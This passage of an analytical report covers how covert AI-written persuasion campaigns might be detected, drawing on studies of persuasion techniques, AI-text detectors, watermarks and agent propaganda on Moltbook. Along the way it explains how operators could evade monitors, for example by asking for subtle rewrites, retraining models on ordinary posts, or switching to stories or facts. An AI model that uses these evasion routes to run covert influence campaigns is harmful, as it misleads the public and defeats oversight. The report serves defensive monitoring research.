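| A reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| The strategies, their frequency and their pairings | 1.61 | 2.15 |
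| The strategies plus the reminder | 2.06 | 2.28 |

The full briefing helped the model a great deal, but people improved by only 0.23 points on average, which was not statistically significant. They gained 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics and 0.04 points on claims about familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people more cynical.

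The reminder had a larger effect on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it was told about the strategies without the reminder, its gap on claims for which it reported no factual knowledge shrank from 0.88 to 0.44, because it judged true claims to be more suspect. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. An automated monitor given a list of manipulative patterns without such a reminder could make the same mistake.

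Two features of the design make the gains hard to apply to monitoring. A language model wrote all of the false claims and none of the true ones, so a reader could have scored well by noticing AI wording. Also, 192 of the 240 false claims came from prompts that included some of the strategy knowledge, so the briefed readers were partly looking for a pattern that the researchers had asked the model to use.

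The same knowledge can help somebody who wants to spread falsehoods. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues gave it to a language model that wrote false claims. Simulated readers rated the results slightly more believable, at up to 2.94 on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.68 without it. Fact-checked claims that had circulated about the same events scored 3.13. Briefing the simulated readers more than cancelled the gain. No people took part, so whether the claims would persuade anyone is unknown. But the test shows that an operator can ask for a particular mix of strategies, so a monitor can't count on a campaign keeping the same one.

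### How subject and setting change the mix

Politicians also use persuasion techniques often when they speak under their own names. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) covers 222 documents from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts, in which annotators marked 7,412 instances of 25 techniques. At least one technique appeared in 50.0% of sentences in the Bulgarian debates, 46.3% in the Polish debates and 58.7% in the Telegram posts.

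Piskorski and colleagues also counted how often each pair of techniques shared a sentence, but did not compare the counts with those expected by chance. Raw counts mostly reflect how common each technique is. Given how many sentences contain each technique, loaded language and doubt would share about 80 sentences by chance, and authority and fear only about six. A count of 20 for authority and fear would therefore strongly suggest that they tend to occur together, even though a count of 80 for loaded language and doubt would not.

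The combinations an analyst finds also depend on the unit of text. In the data center post, the engineer, the doubled bill, Maria and the endorsement each appear in a separate sentence, so an analyst who counts pairs within sentences will find no combinations.

A text's subject influences its rhetoric even more clearly. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues ran a classifier for 16 persuasion techniques on disinformation about COVID-19, climate change, Islam and the war in Ukraine (*A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation*, 2024). The odds of an appeal to authority were 11.37 times as high in the climate texts as in those on the other three subjects. The ratio was 1.90 for appeals to fear in the COVID-19 texts and 19.28 for accusations of hypocrisy in the texts about the war.

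The exact ratios are uncertain because the climate collection has only 254 sentences, the four collections come from different kinds of source, and the classifier makes errors. A classifier that builds on the same research averaged a macro-F1 of 0.24 in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026). But the general result makes sense, since people who dispute climate science have reason to cite scientific bodies, just as people who worry about power lines have reason to cite a grid engineer.

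Pairings can also change with the subject. In the corpus that Guo and colleagues studied, conspiracy and the group based on liking occurred together less often than expected overall, but more often than expected in claims about health, the environment and religion. If a monitor compares suspicious posts about data centers with posts about everything else, many of the differences will come from the subject.

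### Technique profiles as features for a classifier

Other researchers classify texts by their whole rhetorical profile rather than by individual pairs. *Exploring the Usability of Persuasion Techniques for Downstream Misinformation-related Classification Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Piskorski and Stefanovitch, 2024) measures how well several summary figures separate ordinary texts from conspiracy theories, extremely partisan news, propaganda and fake news. These figures include *density* (the number of techniques per sentence), *diversity* (the number of different techniques) and *complexity* (the share of techniques that overlap with others), which comes closest to measuring combinations.

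Each figure's score measures how much its distribution differs between the two kinds of text, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). In a large collection of conspiracy texts, density and diversity each scored 0.42 and complexity scored 0.36. Complexity therefore helped distinguish the two kinds of text, but less than counting techniques did. It may also add nothing to those counts, because a text with more techniques will have more overlaps by chance.

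Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude baseline, the number of sentences in the text. It scored 0.12 on the conspiracy collection, well below the technique features. But on one large fake-news collection it scored 0.29, while the best technique feature scored 0.11. Profiles worked better for conspiracy theories, partisan news and propaganda than for fake news in general. This is reasonable, since a false report can be written in a dry style.

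Profiles can also help a language model that reads the text itself. In *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025), models first explained which of six broad persuasion strategies a text used, then decided whether it was disinformation. This beat competing methods by 15% on average across five models and five datasets.

*ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described each text with 17 numbers, one for each of six persuasion strategies, five emotions and six roles such as aggressor or sufferer. Four language models voted on whether each feature was present. When they disagreed, the system moved the training label towards 0.5 so that a smaller model would not learn to treat doubtful answers as certain. The smaller model then combined its estimates of the 17 numbers with the wording of the text.

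This combination reached a macro-F1 of 0.846, compared with 0.814 for RoBERTa-large, a standard text classifier that used only the wording. The difference is modest, and RoBERTa's scores varied by nearly as much between training runs. In one test, the full system recognised 81% of the disinformation and wrongly flagged about 12% of the reliable texts. Luo and colleagues warn that such errors could affect legitimate content and recommend using the system only as an aid to human judgement.

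Both of these systems were trained or tested on collections that separate disinformation from reliable information. In one collection, the truthful articles come from reputable outlets and the fake ones from unreliable sources. A profile that separates the two might therefore reflect the style of professional journalism. An angry resident's honest writing about a data center would also lack that style, so the profile could misclassify it as disinformation.

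### From a combination to a campaign

To treat a combination as evidence of a covert campaign, a monitor needs to know how common it is in two places: in the campaign's messages and in authentic messages on the same subject. The *likelihood ratio* compares them:

likelihood ratio = P(combination | campaign) / P(combination | authentic posts on the same subject)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the share of campaign posts that contain the combination. As an invented example, suppose authority and fear appear together in 40% of a campaign's posts and 35% of authentic ones. The likelihood ratio is 40/35, or about 1.14, so finding the pair in a post only slightly raises the odds that it belongs to the campaign, multiplying them by 1.14.

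If 100 of 1,000 posts belong to the campaign, 40 campaign posts and 315 authentic ones will contain the pair. A monitor who flags all 355 will be correct 11.3% of the time, compared with 10% for picking posts at random.

A high PMI does not fix this. PMI compares a pair with chance inside one collection, while the likelihood ratio compares two collections. The two measures fit together as follows:

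ratio for the pair = ratio for a × ratio for b × 2^(PMI in campaign − PMI in authentic posts)

Suppose a campaign uses authority in 60% of its posts and fear in 50%, compared with 30% and 20% in authentic posts, and that the two techniques occur independently in both collections. The pair then appears in 30% of campaign posts and 6% of authentic ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. That is useful evidence, but all of it comes from the separate techniques (2 × 2.5). A combination adds evidence only if the techniques are more strongly associated in the campaign than in authentic posts. The core that Guo and colleagues found could have an equally high PMI in false claims and in sincere posts by worried people, in which case the combination would add no evidence.

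When the ratio is weak, it takes many posts to build strong evidence. If 40 of an account's 100 posts contain the pair from the first example, multiplying the evidence from all 100 gives a ratio of about 1.7. With 1,000 posts in the same proportions, the ratio would be over 200, but only if every post were independent evidence, which posts by one person are not. A sincere campaigner who cites the same engineer and electric bill every day can easily exceed the 35% average, so a monitor comparing account profiles has to know how much authentic accounts vary.

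Searching for the most suspicious combination can also produce false positives. Thirteen groups make 78 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about four of them will look significant by chance if no real difference exists. A monitor who picks the best pair after seeing the data should test it on messages that were not used to choose it.

### The missing comparison texts

None of the collections above contains the data for both halves of the ratio for a covert campaign. Guo and colleagues' collection has very few true claims, and Leite and colleagues deliberately left out trustworthy texts. The parliamentary debates show how politicians argue openly, but there is no set of covert posts about the same bills to compare them with. The collections used for the classifiers do contain reliable texts, but their labels concern truth, which doesn't identify covert campaigns because these can also make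 true claims.

The largest gap for campaigns about AI is the lack of a collection of authentic messages on the subject. To judge the data center post, a monitor would want posts and letters from real residents, on the same platform and in the same weeks, labelled by the same software. These should include messages from supporters as well as opponents, because promised jobs and doubled bills call for different rhetoric. They should also include messages from openly organised groups, whose members may all copy the same paragraph, and from sincere people who used a chatbot to tidy their letters. Without these last two groups, a monitor might find a pattern that identifies organised or AI-assisted messages but doesn't distinguish covert campaigns from legitimate ones.

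Collecting such messages takes more than downloading a council's public comments, because some of those comments may be fake, as some of the California emails may have been. Covert messages in the authentic collection make the evidence look weaker than it is. Suppose a combination appears in 40% of campaign posts and 10% of authentic ones, a ratio of 4. If a fifth of the supposedly authentic collection comes from the campaign, the combination will appear in 16% of that collection, and the ratio will drop to 2.5.

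## How AI-written persuasion differs from human-written persuasion

Covert messages are hard to collect, but researchers can generate AI-written examples to compare with human writing by asking language models for persuasive text. Some groups have measured how easily software detects the persuasion in this text, and others have counted the techniques the models used. In both cases, the results depended heavily on what the researchers asked the models to write.

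### The Persuaficial benchmark

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts. They started with persuasive passages written by people, which included news paragraphs in six languages (English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian), English posts on X by diplomats and officials, and English comments from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that marks replies which changed somebody's mind. Four language models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) produced four versions of each passage.

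The same four models also classified texts by whether they contained persuasion, without seeing any worked examples. A typical test had 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive ones, and people wrote all of the non-persuasive texts. The table compares F1 on the English AI versions with F1 on the human originals.

| Version | What the model had to do | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keep the meaning and the level of persuasion | −0.67% |
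| Intensified | Make the persuasion stronger | +5.33% |
| Open-ended | Write freely from a neutral one-sentence summary | +9.75% |
| Subtle | Make the persuasion harder to notice | −20.42% |

The other five languages showed the same pattern. All these scores measure whether a detector identifies persuasion, not whether it detects that AI wrote the text.

The averages hide large differences between detectors. Every version of a passage faced the same 500 non-persuasive texts, so F1 could change only if a detector caught more or fewer of the persuasive ones. This makes it possible to work back from the published scores to the share of texts that each detector flagged. With equal numbers of both kinds of text,

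F1 = 2r ÷ (r + 1 + f)

where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. On open-ended news texts from three of the four generating models, GPT-4.1 Mini scored exactly 0.8969. A detector gets that score if it catches all 500 persuasive texts and wrongly flags 115 of the others, so f is 23%. The formula then gives r for the other versions, and the same method works for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| English news texts | Flagged by GPT-4.1 Mini | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
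|---|---|---|
| Human, persuasive | 72% | 89% |
| Paraphrase | 66% | 89% |
| Intensified | 85% | 97% |
| Open-ended | 100% | 100% |
| Subtle | 31% | 71% |
| Human, non-persuasive | 23% | 46% |

GPT-4.1 Mini flagged subtle rewrites only a little more often than texts with no persuasion in them. Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 on the subtle rewrites fell by 14%, compared with 46% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but it also flagged almost half of the non-persuasive texts. A monitor who used Gemini would catch more subtle persuasion but would have to read through far more false alarms.

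The Reddit results are almost useless as a test of detection. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 98% of the persuasive human comments and 95% of the non-persuasive ones, and its F1 of 0.67 is what a detector would score by flagging every comment. The labels probably caused this, because a comment that changes nobody's mind is still an attempt to persuade. Without the Reddit texts, the average drop for subtle rewrites would be about 25%.

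### Does a subtle rewrite hide persuasion or remove it?

A model asked to be subtle may keep the persuasion and remove the signs of it, or it may persuade less. For example, the invented data center post contains the sentence "If the council approves it, your electric bill could double." A subtle version might be "Approval might have some effect on what households pay for electricity." It isn't clear that a detector would be wrong to let this version pass, because it is much less frightening.

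Modzelewski and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators check 400 of the English texts. Both annotators approved about 98% of them on the persuasion criteria, which covered only whether a text contained any persuasion and whether it followed the instruction. The annotators did not judge whether a subtle rewrite was as persuasive as its original.

The wording of GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle rewrites suggests that they lost at least some of the human originals' persuasiveness. The rewrites used "might" more often, addressed the reader as "you" less often, and contained more plain statements and fewer questions and exclamations. A hedge such as "might" weakens a claim as well as disguising it, though a plain statement can be as persuasive as an exclamation.

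Detector scores don't show whether the subtle rewrites persuade readers as well as the originals do. To test that, researchers would have to show the two versions to different groups of readers and measure how far each group's opinions moved. If they moved equally far, detectors would have a serious weakness, because subtle text could escape detection without losing influence. If the subtle versions moved people less, an operator could avoid detection only by giving up some influence. The scores also depend on the detectors' instructions. Modzelewski and colleagues told the detectors to answer "no" when unsure, and subtle texts are the most likely to be uncertain cases.

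### Differences in style

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 1,500 persuasive English passages with their AI versions on 196 features of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. They measured each difference with *Cohen's d* for pairs, which is the average difference between the AI version and its original, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.41 means that the AI version scores higher in about 92% of pairs, and a d of −0.42 means that it scores lower in about 66%. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini:

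| Feature | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Repetition of words | −0.75 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.73 |
| Inverted word order | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.45 | −0.54 |

The other three models also used more varied content words (0.60 to 1.34). Llama wrote longer sentences than people did in all three kinds of rewriting (0.73 to 0.88). In open-ended texts, every model gave the reader more commands, and the effect was about twice as large for Gemma (1.25) as for GPT-4.1 Mini (0.60). The published values for subtle rewrites by Gemma and Gemini are identical to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

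Length explains part of the open-ended result. The human texts in the English sample averaged 117 words and the open-ended ones 60, and a short text has less room for repeated words. Length can't explain the whole difference, because the paraphrases averaged 111 words and still had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts.

These features may have little to do with persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate the style of AI persuasion from that of AI writing in general, and Shan, Lee and Hao had already found a more varied vocabulary in other kinds of AI-generated text. Classifiers trained on the features could still separate GPT-4.1 Mini's texts from human ones, with an F1 of about 0.75 for paraphrases, 0.86 for subtle rewrites and 0.97 for open-ended texts. The subtle rewrites were therefore easier than the paraphrases to recognise as that model's work, although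 they were harder to notice as persuasion.

### Which techniques the models choose

Persuaficial treats persuasion as present or absent, while *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) counts individual techniques. The researchers reduced 1,000 news articles to one-sentence theses and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write propaganda and neutral articles from those theses. They compared the results with human-written propaganda and neutral news.

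One detector classified whole articles as propaganda or not, with an F1 of 0.98. Six others each detected one technique, with an average F1 of 0.82. That is far above the scores of most earlier technique detectors, but the task was easier because these detectors classified whole sentences and covered only common techniques. When the researchers tried to find the exact phrases, F1 was 0.30.

Three experts also annotated 200 of Llama's articles. The detector's counts of loaded language agreed fairly closely with theirs, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.75. For appeals to fear, kappa was only 0.45 to 0.52 between the detector and the experts, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 among the experts themselves. The detector's agreement with the experts on doubt was as low as 0.03, so Jose and colleagues dropped that technique. The table shows how often the AI-written propaganda used four of the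 other techniques, compared with human propaganda.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as often | No significant difference | About twice as often |
| Name-calling | No significant difference | About a third as often | About half as often |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as often | More often | More often |
| Loaded language | More often | More often | More often |

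A monitor who had learned from GPT-4o's articles to expect AI propaganda to be full of fear would find nothing unusual in Llama's. The GPT-4o figure is itself uncertain. The experts checked the detector only on Llama's articles, so unequal error rates could account for part of the difference. The detector was also sensitive to particular words. It flagged a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, so a model that often writes "our democracy" will score highly for flag-waving. The counts are per article, so longer articles have more chances to contain a technique.

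The instructions probably also explain much of the difference between AI and human propaganda. Jose and colleagues asked for extreme, one-sided articles in an urgent tone, while the human propagandists had no such instructions. Llama's propaganda articles contained about 24 techniques on average, compared with fewer than three in its neutral news articles. That difference is much larger than most of the differences between AI and human propaganda.

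Further training can also change the profile. Jose and colleagues retrained Llama in three ways to prefer neutral writing, then asked it for propaganda again. The detector had classified 77% of the original model's articles as propaganda. That share fell to 14% after training on neutral examples alone and to 28% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected articles. ORPO, which combines the two approaches, reduced it to 10% and cut the average number of techniques from 24.1 to 1.8. Telling GPT-4o not to write propaganda had almost no effect when the next instruction asked for it.

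An operator with a downloadable model could presumably train it in the opposite direction, or towards the most ordinary-looking mix of techniques. Operators can also choose between models. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request for propaganda, so the comparison covers only models that complied.

### The same models with other instructions

Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues, in *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, gave 19 human-written propaganda articles to ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Falcon. Each chatbot wrote a matching version of every article in a stronger, more persuasive tone. One researcher then marked the techniques by hand in all 114 texts. The AI versions had more loaded language and more appeals to authority and fear. They also used a narrower range of techniques, and some, including name-calling, became rarer. Length probably doesn't explain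 these differences, since the AI articles averaged about 440 words and the human ones 465.

These findings are preliminary and come from a single annotator, but they partly agree with *When Agents Persuade* that models add emotional wording when they have to sound more forceful. The changes were largest in Grok and DeepSeek and smallest in Le Chat and Falcon.

AI models use a very different mix of persuasive techniques when nobody asks for propaganda. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions from Reddit, and compared 7,657 AI replies with 372 popular human comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human comments. Appeals to negative emotions were about 10 percentage points more common in the human comments, and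 citations of non-experts' experience were about 8 points more common. On this evidence, the story about Maria in the data center post would look slightly more like human writing than AI writing.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic became even more common, at 77.4%. Telling a model to persuade therefore does not necessarily make it use fear and loaded language. Techniques also varied by subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of AI replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Qwen3 used more positive emotion than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence.

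Poungpeth and colleagues seem too hopeful in suggesting that differences this large might make AI-written misinformation easy to detect. They compared chatbot replies with Reddit comments, which differ in purpose and format as well as authorship. An operator who wants posts that look like Reddit comments will tell the model to write them that way, which may make the differences smaller.

In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 attack 972 press releases from US defence, intelligence and research agencies. Each model used each of 23 techniques on each release, once as a press statement and once as a social media post, for a total of 134,136 messages. Because the instructions determined the technique in every message, the dataset can't show which techniques a model would use without such instructions.

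Kao and colleagues found that models can express the same technique differently. They counted words linked to five moral values. In GPT-4's appeals to authority, 42% of these words concerned authority and 21% concerned care for others. In Gemma 2's, 26% concerned authority and 38% concerned care. The study had no human messages for comparison, so these differences between models are not evidence of how AI writing differs from human writing.

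The experiments don't support a single profile of AI-written persuasion. Fear appeals can be four times as common in AI-written text as in human propaganda, or no more common. A monitor who knew the model, the instruction and the subject could make a reasonable guess at the mix of techniques, but monitors usually don't know the model or the instruction behind a covert campaign.

### AI agents on Moltbook

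Researchers wrote the instructions in all of these experiments, but people other than the researchers set up the agents on Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where AI agents post and comment. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) examined 673,127 posts by about 94,000 of these agents, collected up to March 2026. GPT-4o-mini labelled whether each post was political and whether it was propaganda, defined as using persuasion techniques in a deliberate attempt to shape a collective attitude or behaviour. The labels agreed fairly well with those of two experts (kappa of 0.64 to 0.71).

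Political propaganda made up only 1% of all posts but 42% of political posts. Only 1,402 agents wrote any of it, and 50 of them wrote 49% of it. Five communities held 70% of the propaganda, but posts of all kinds were concentrated in a few communities. The largest community held 56% of the political propaganda and 62% of all posts on the site.

Jose and colleagues also looked for agents that kept repeating a message. Of the 347 agents that repeatedly posted political propaganda within one community, 71 met the threshold for repetition, meaning that at least half of the possible pairs of the agent's posts counted as the same narrative. Only 17 of the 239 agents active in several communities met that threshold across communities. Other agents mostly did not join in, and 69% of the comments under these posts were neither political nor propaganda.

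The concentration and repetition are more useful than the 1% figure because a monitor can measure both without knowing who wrote a post. But neither is specific to AI, since human propaganda on social media also tends to come from a few very active accounts. The study doesn't break propaganda down by technique, and some Moltbook accounts may belong to the same person or to people pretending to be agents.

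A simulation also suggests that messages reveal only part of an agent's strategy. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), AI agents planned how to persuade other agents before posting, but only partly carried out those plans in their messages. Agents that weren't instructed to persuade also passed on the persuaders' positions.

### Persuading with facts

Most of the models in the counts of persuasion techniques are now old. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 date from early 2025 or before, and the Persuaficial texts come from models used in July 2025. *Spontaneous Persuasion* includes no models newer than 2025. Some experiments on how well AI persuades people used models from 2026, but they counted factual claims instead of techniques.

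In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either a human or an AI persuader. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues and had time to prepare. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

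AI appears to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it gave more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and was no longer more persuasive than the debaters, who had since received coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. False claims therefore seem to have helped too.

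*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found a similar pattern. Across 91,000 conversations, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76 on average, although the uncertainty was large (0.05 to 0.99). GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when asked to argue with information, and fewer than 10 with other strategies. The 2026 experiments on policy opinions used the same information-based approach, so their density of facts is also partly due to the instruction.

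Newer models may also supply more facts under the same instruction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instruction from the 2025 study with a newer model and a subset of the issues. It found 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier figure of 0.70. The comparison was not controlled, so the model may not be the only cause of the increase.

A detector that looks for emotional language could miss this kind of persuasion. Suppose the data center post read: "The site would use as much power as 200,000 homes. The county's last two substations ran 40% over budget, and residents paid for both." The figures are invented for this example. The post is clearly meant to persuade, but it contains no loaded language, name-calling or named authority. Its one-sided choice of facts is card stacking, which is not on the 2019 list of techniques. Most of the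 language models tested in *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) detected loaded language and name-calling well, but some other techniques were harder to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, which would make its messages look even calmer.

A monitor could instead count factual claims, and the experiment with limited AI gives a rough idea of how much that would reveal about authorship. At human length, the AI made just under two claims per message, and the coached debaters made about one. But the debaters typed their replies in under two minutes. A grid engineer with an evening to write to the council, or a campaign group with a fact sheet, could easily match the AI.

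Counting claims would also work less well on short posts, which have no room for 37 claims. After coaching, the debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI with fewer than half as many claims, which suggests that AI doesn't need 37 to persuade. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did as well as those who relied on facts. An operator who expected monitors to count claims could therefore ask the model for a story instead.

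## How well AI-written text can be recognised

Counting the persuasion techniques or facts in a post won't reliably reveal that AI wrote it. Software built to detect AI text mostly ignores persuasion and measures how predictable the wording is, or how closely the text resembles known AI writing. The best detectors now do well on long English texts, but covert campaigns also publish short posts in many languages, and these are much harder to detect.

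### Four kinds of detector

The most direct approach is a *trained classifier*, which learns from texts labelled as written by a human or by AI. It can be very accurate on text that resembles its training examples. As Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) note in *Propaganda Forensics*, that accuracy carries over poorly to text from other models, on other subjects or in other languages, so developers have to keep adding examples from new models.

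Some detectors need no labelled examples and measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and usually chooses one of the more likely ones, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. The detector runs a language model over the text and averages the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). A high average counts as a sign of AI. Binoculars, a well-known detector of this type, uses two models. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the same model. This helps with unusual subjects, where the text would be improbable under any model.

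Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that predictability is easiest to judge with the model that wrote the text. But a monitor rarely knows which model that was, and formulaic human writing can also be very predictable.

DetectGPT compares a text with many altered versions of itself. It changes some of the words and uses a language model to calculate how probable each version is. AI wording tends to be close to the most probable way of putting something, so most changes make it less probable. Changes to a person's wording have a less consistent effect. Icard and colleagues report that such comparisons are less accurate when someone has edited the text, or when it comes from a model further trained on human feedback, as most chatbots are. A related method has a model rewrite the text and measures how much the wording changes.

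A *watermark* is different because the model has to add it while writing. In one widely used scheme, a secret rule uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green tokens. Anyone who has the rule can then count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain at least 130 by chance, so a text with that many almost certainly has a watermark. The same proportion is much weaker evidence in a short text, because 13% of human texts of 20 tokens would contain at least 13 green ones.

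Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test on news articles in which this scheme caught 99.8% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1%. Its main weakness is that whoever runs the model has to cooperate.

### What happens on short posts

Predictability scores are also unreliable for short texts, because they average over only a few tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026) tested this in *How Short Is Too Short?*, using Wikipedia passages, news, product reviews, and AI texts from two small downloadable models. They set the threshold for Binoculars to flag 5% of 200-token human texts, and at the same threshold it flagged 29% of 10-token human texts.

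If human scores follow a bell curve whose average doesn't depend on length, the false positive rate at length n is

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the developer set the threshold, z is the point on a standard bell curve with the target rate above it, and Φ gives the share of the curve below a given point. For a target of 1%, z is 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root is 0.5, so the threshold drops to 1.16 and the detector flags 12.2% of human texts.

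Simpler detectors can err in the other direction. A basic log-likelihood detector, which uses only the average described above, flagged just 1% of the 10-token human texts, because short texts scored as less predictable in general. Janga and Zhan could fix both problems by setting a separate threshold for each length, but this didn't add evidence to the short texts.

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged by Binoculars, 200-token threshold | AI texts caught by Binoculars, separate thresholds | AI texts caught by log-likelihood, separate thresholds |
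|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

The invented data center post has 76 words, or roughly 100 tokens. At that length, with a false positive rate of about 5%, Binoculars would miss seven in ten AI-written texts. Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of them. They suggest that a detector should report that a text is too short when it can't catch enough AI writing at that length. That seems to me the right rule for most social media posts.

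The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. For 50-token texts, a log-likelihood threshold that flagged about 5% of human texts overall flagged 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from the news.

Detectors made for social media can fail too. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a test on posts about disasters, one such detector flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Another detector flagged 1.8% of the AI-written posts and 1.4% of the human ones, so its false positive rate was low only because it rarely flagged anything.

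In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic test. They had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, giving the models a profile of each user and sometimes the user's earlier conversations. Existing detectors had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. A classifier trained on these imitations reached 0.97 on users it had not seen. It scored at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it scored 0.73. But on posts from real Twitter bots, its AUROC was 0.71.

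Operators can make AI-written posts harder to detect just by making them sound natural. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested detection on posts about 11 controversial subjects, generated by GPT and Llama models both as released and after further training on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets. A classifier trained on examples from the same models recognised posts from the unmodified models with up to 99% accuracy, but did significantly worse on posts from the retrained ones. Detectors trained without such examples did particularly badly on the retrained models' posts. Human readers judged posts from a retrained GPT-4o correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

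### Commercial detectors and other languages

Newer commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes on longer texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, Pangram 4. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022 as AI-written, and there was very little AI-generated text online then. On a benchmark of mostly 2023-era AI text, their figures imply that it caught about 87%.

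In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, also made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent frontier models. The AI texts included Reddit posts, so old claims that detectors don't work are out of date. Still, with no errors on only 200 human texts, the false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%. The web pages all had at least 500 characters, more than the data center post has.

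Results are weaker outside English. On a multilingual benchmark, Pangram 4 detected 71% of the AI texts, an open version of Pangram detected 36%, and Binoculars detected 15%. The AI texts came from 2023-era models and covered only some languages, so these figures are a rough guide to current performance.

Visokay and colleagues set the open detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. A monitor who relied on the benchmark figure would badly underestimate false alarms, especially in bilingual communities.

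### Errors against second-language writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that detectors flagged English texts by non-native speakers more often than texts by native speakers. Comparisons like this are hard to interpret because the two groups may also write about different subjects for different purposes. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by running 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after native-speaking editors at an academic editing company corrected them.

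The table shows false positive rates for five of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which Park and colleagues treat as human-written.

| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

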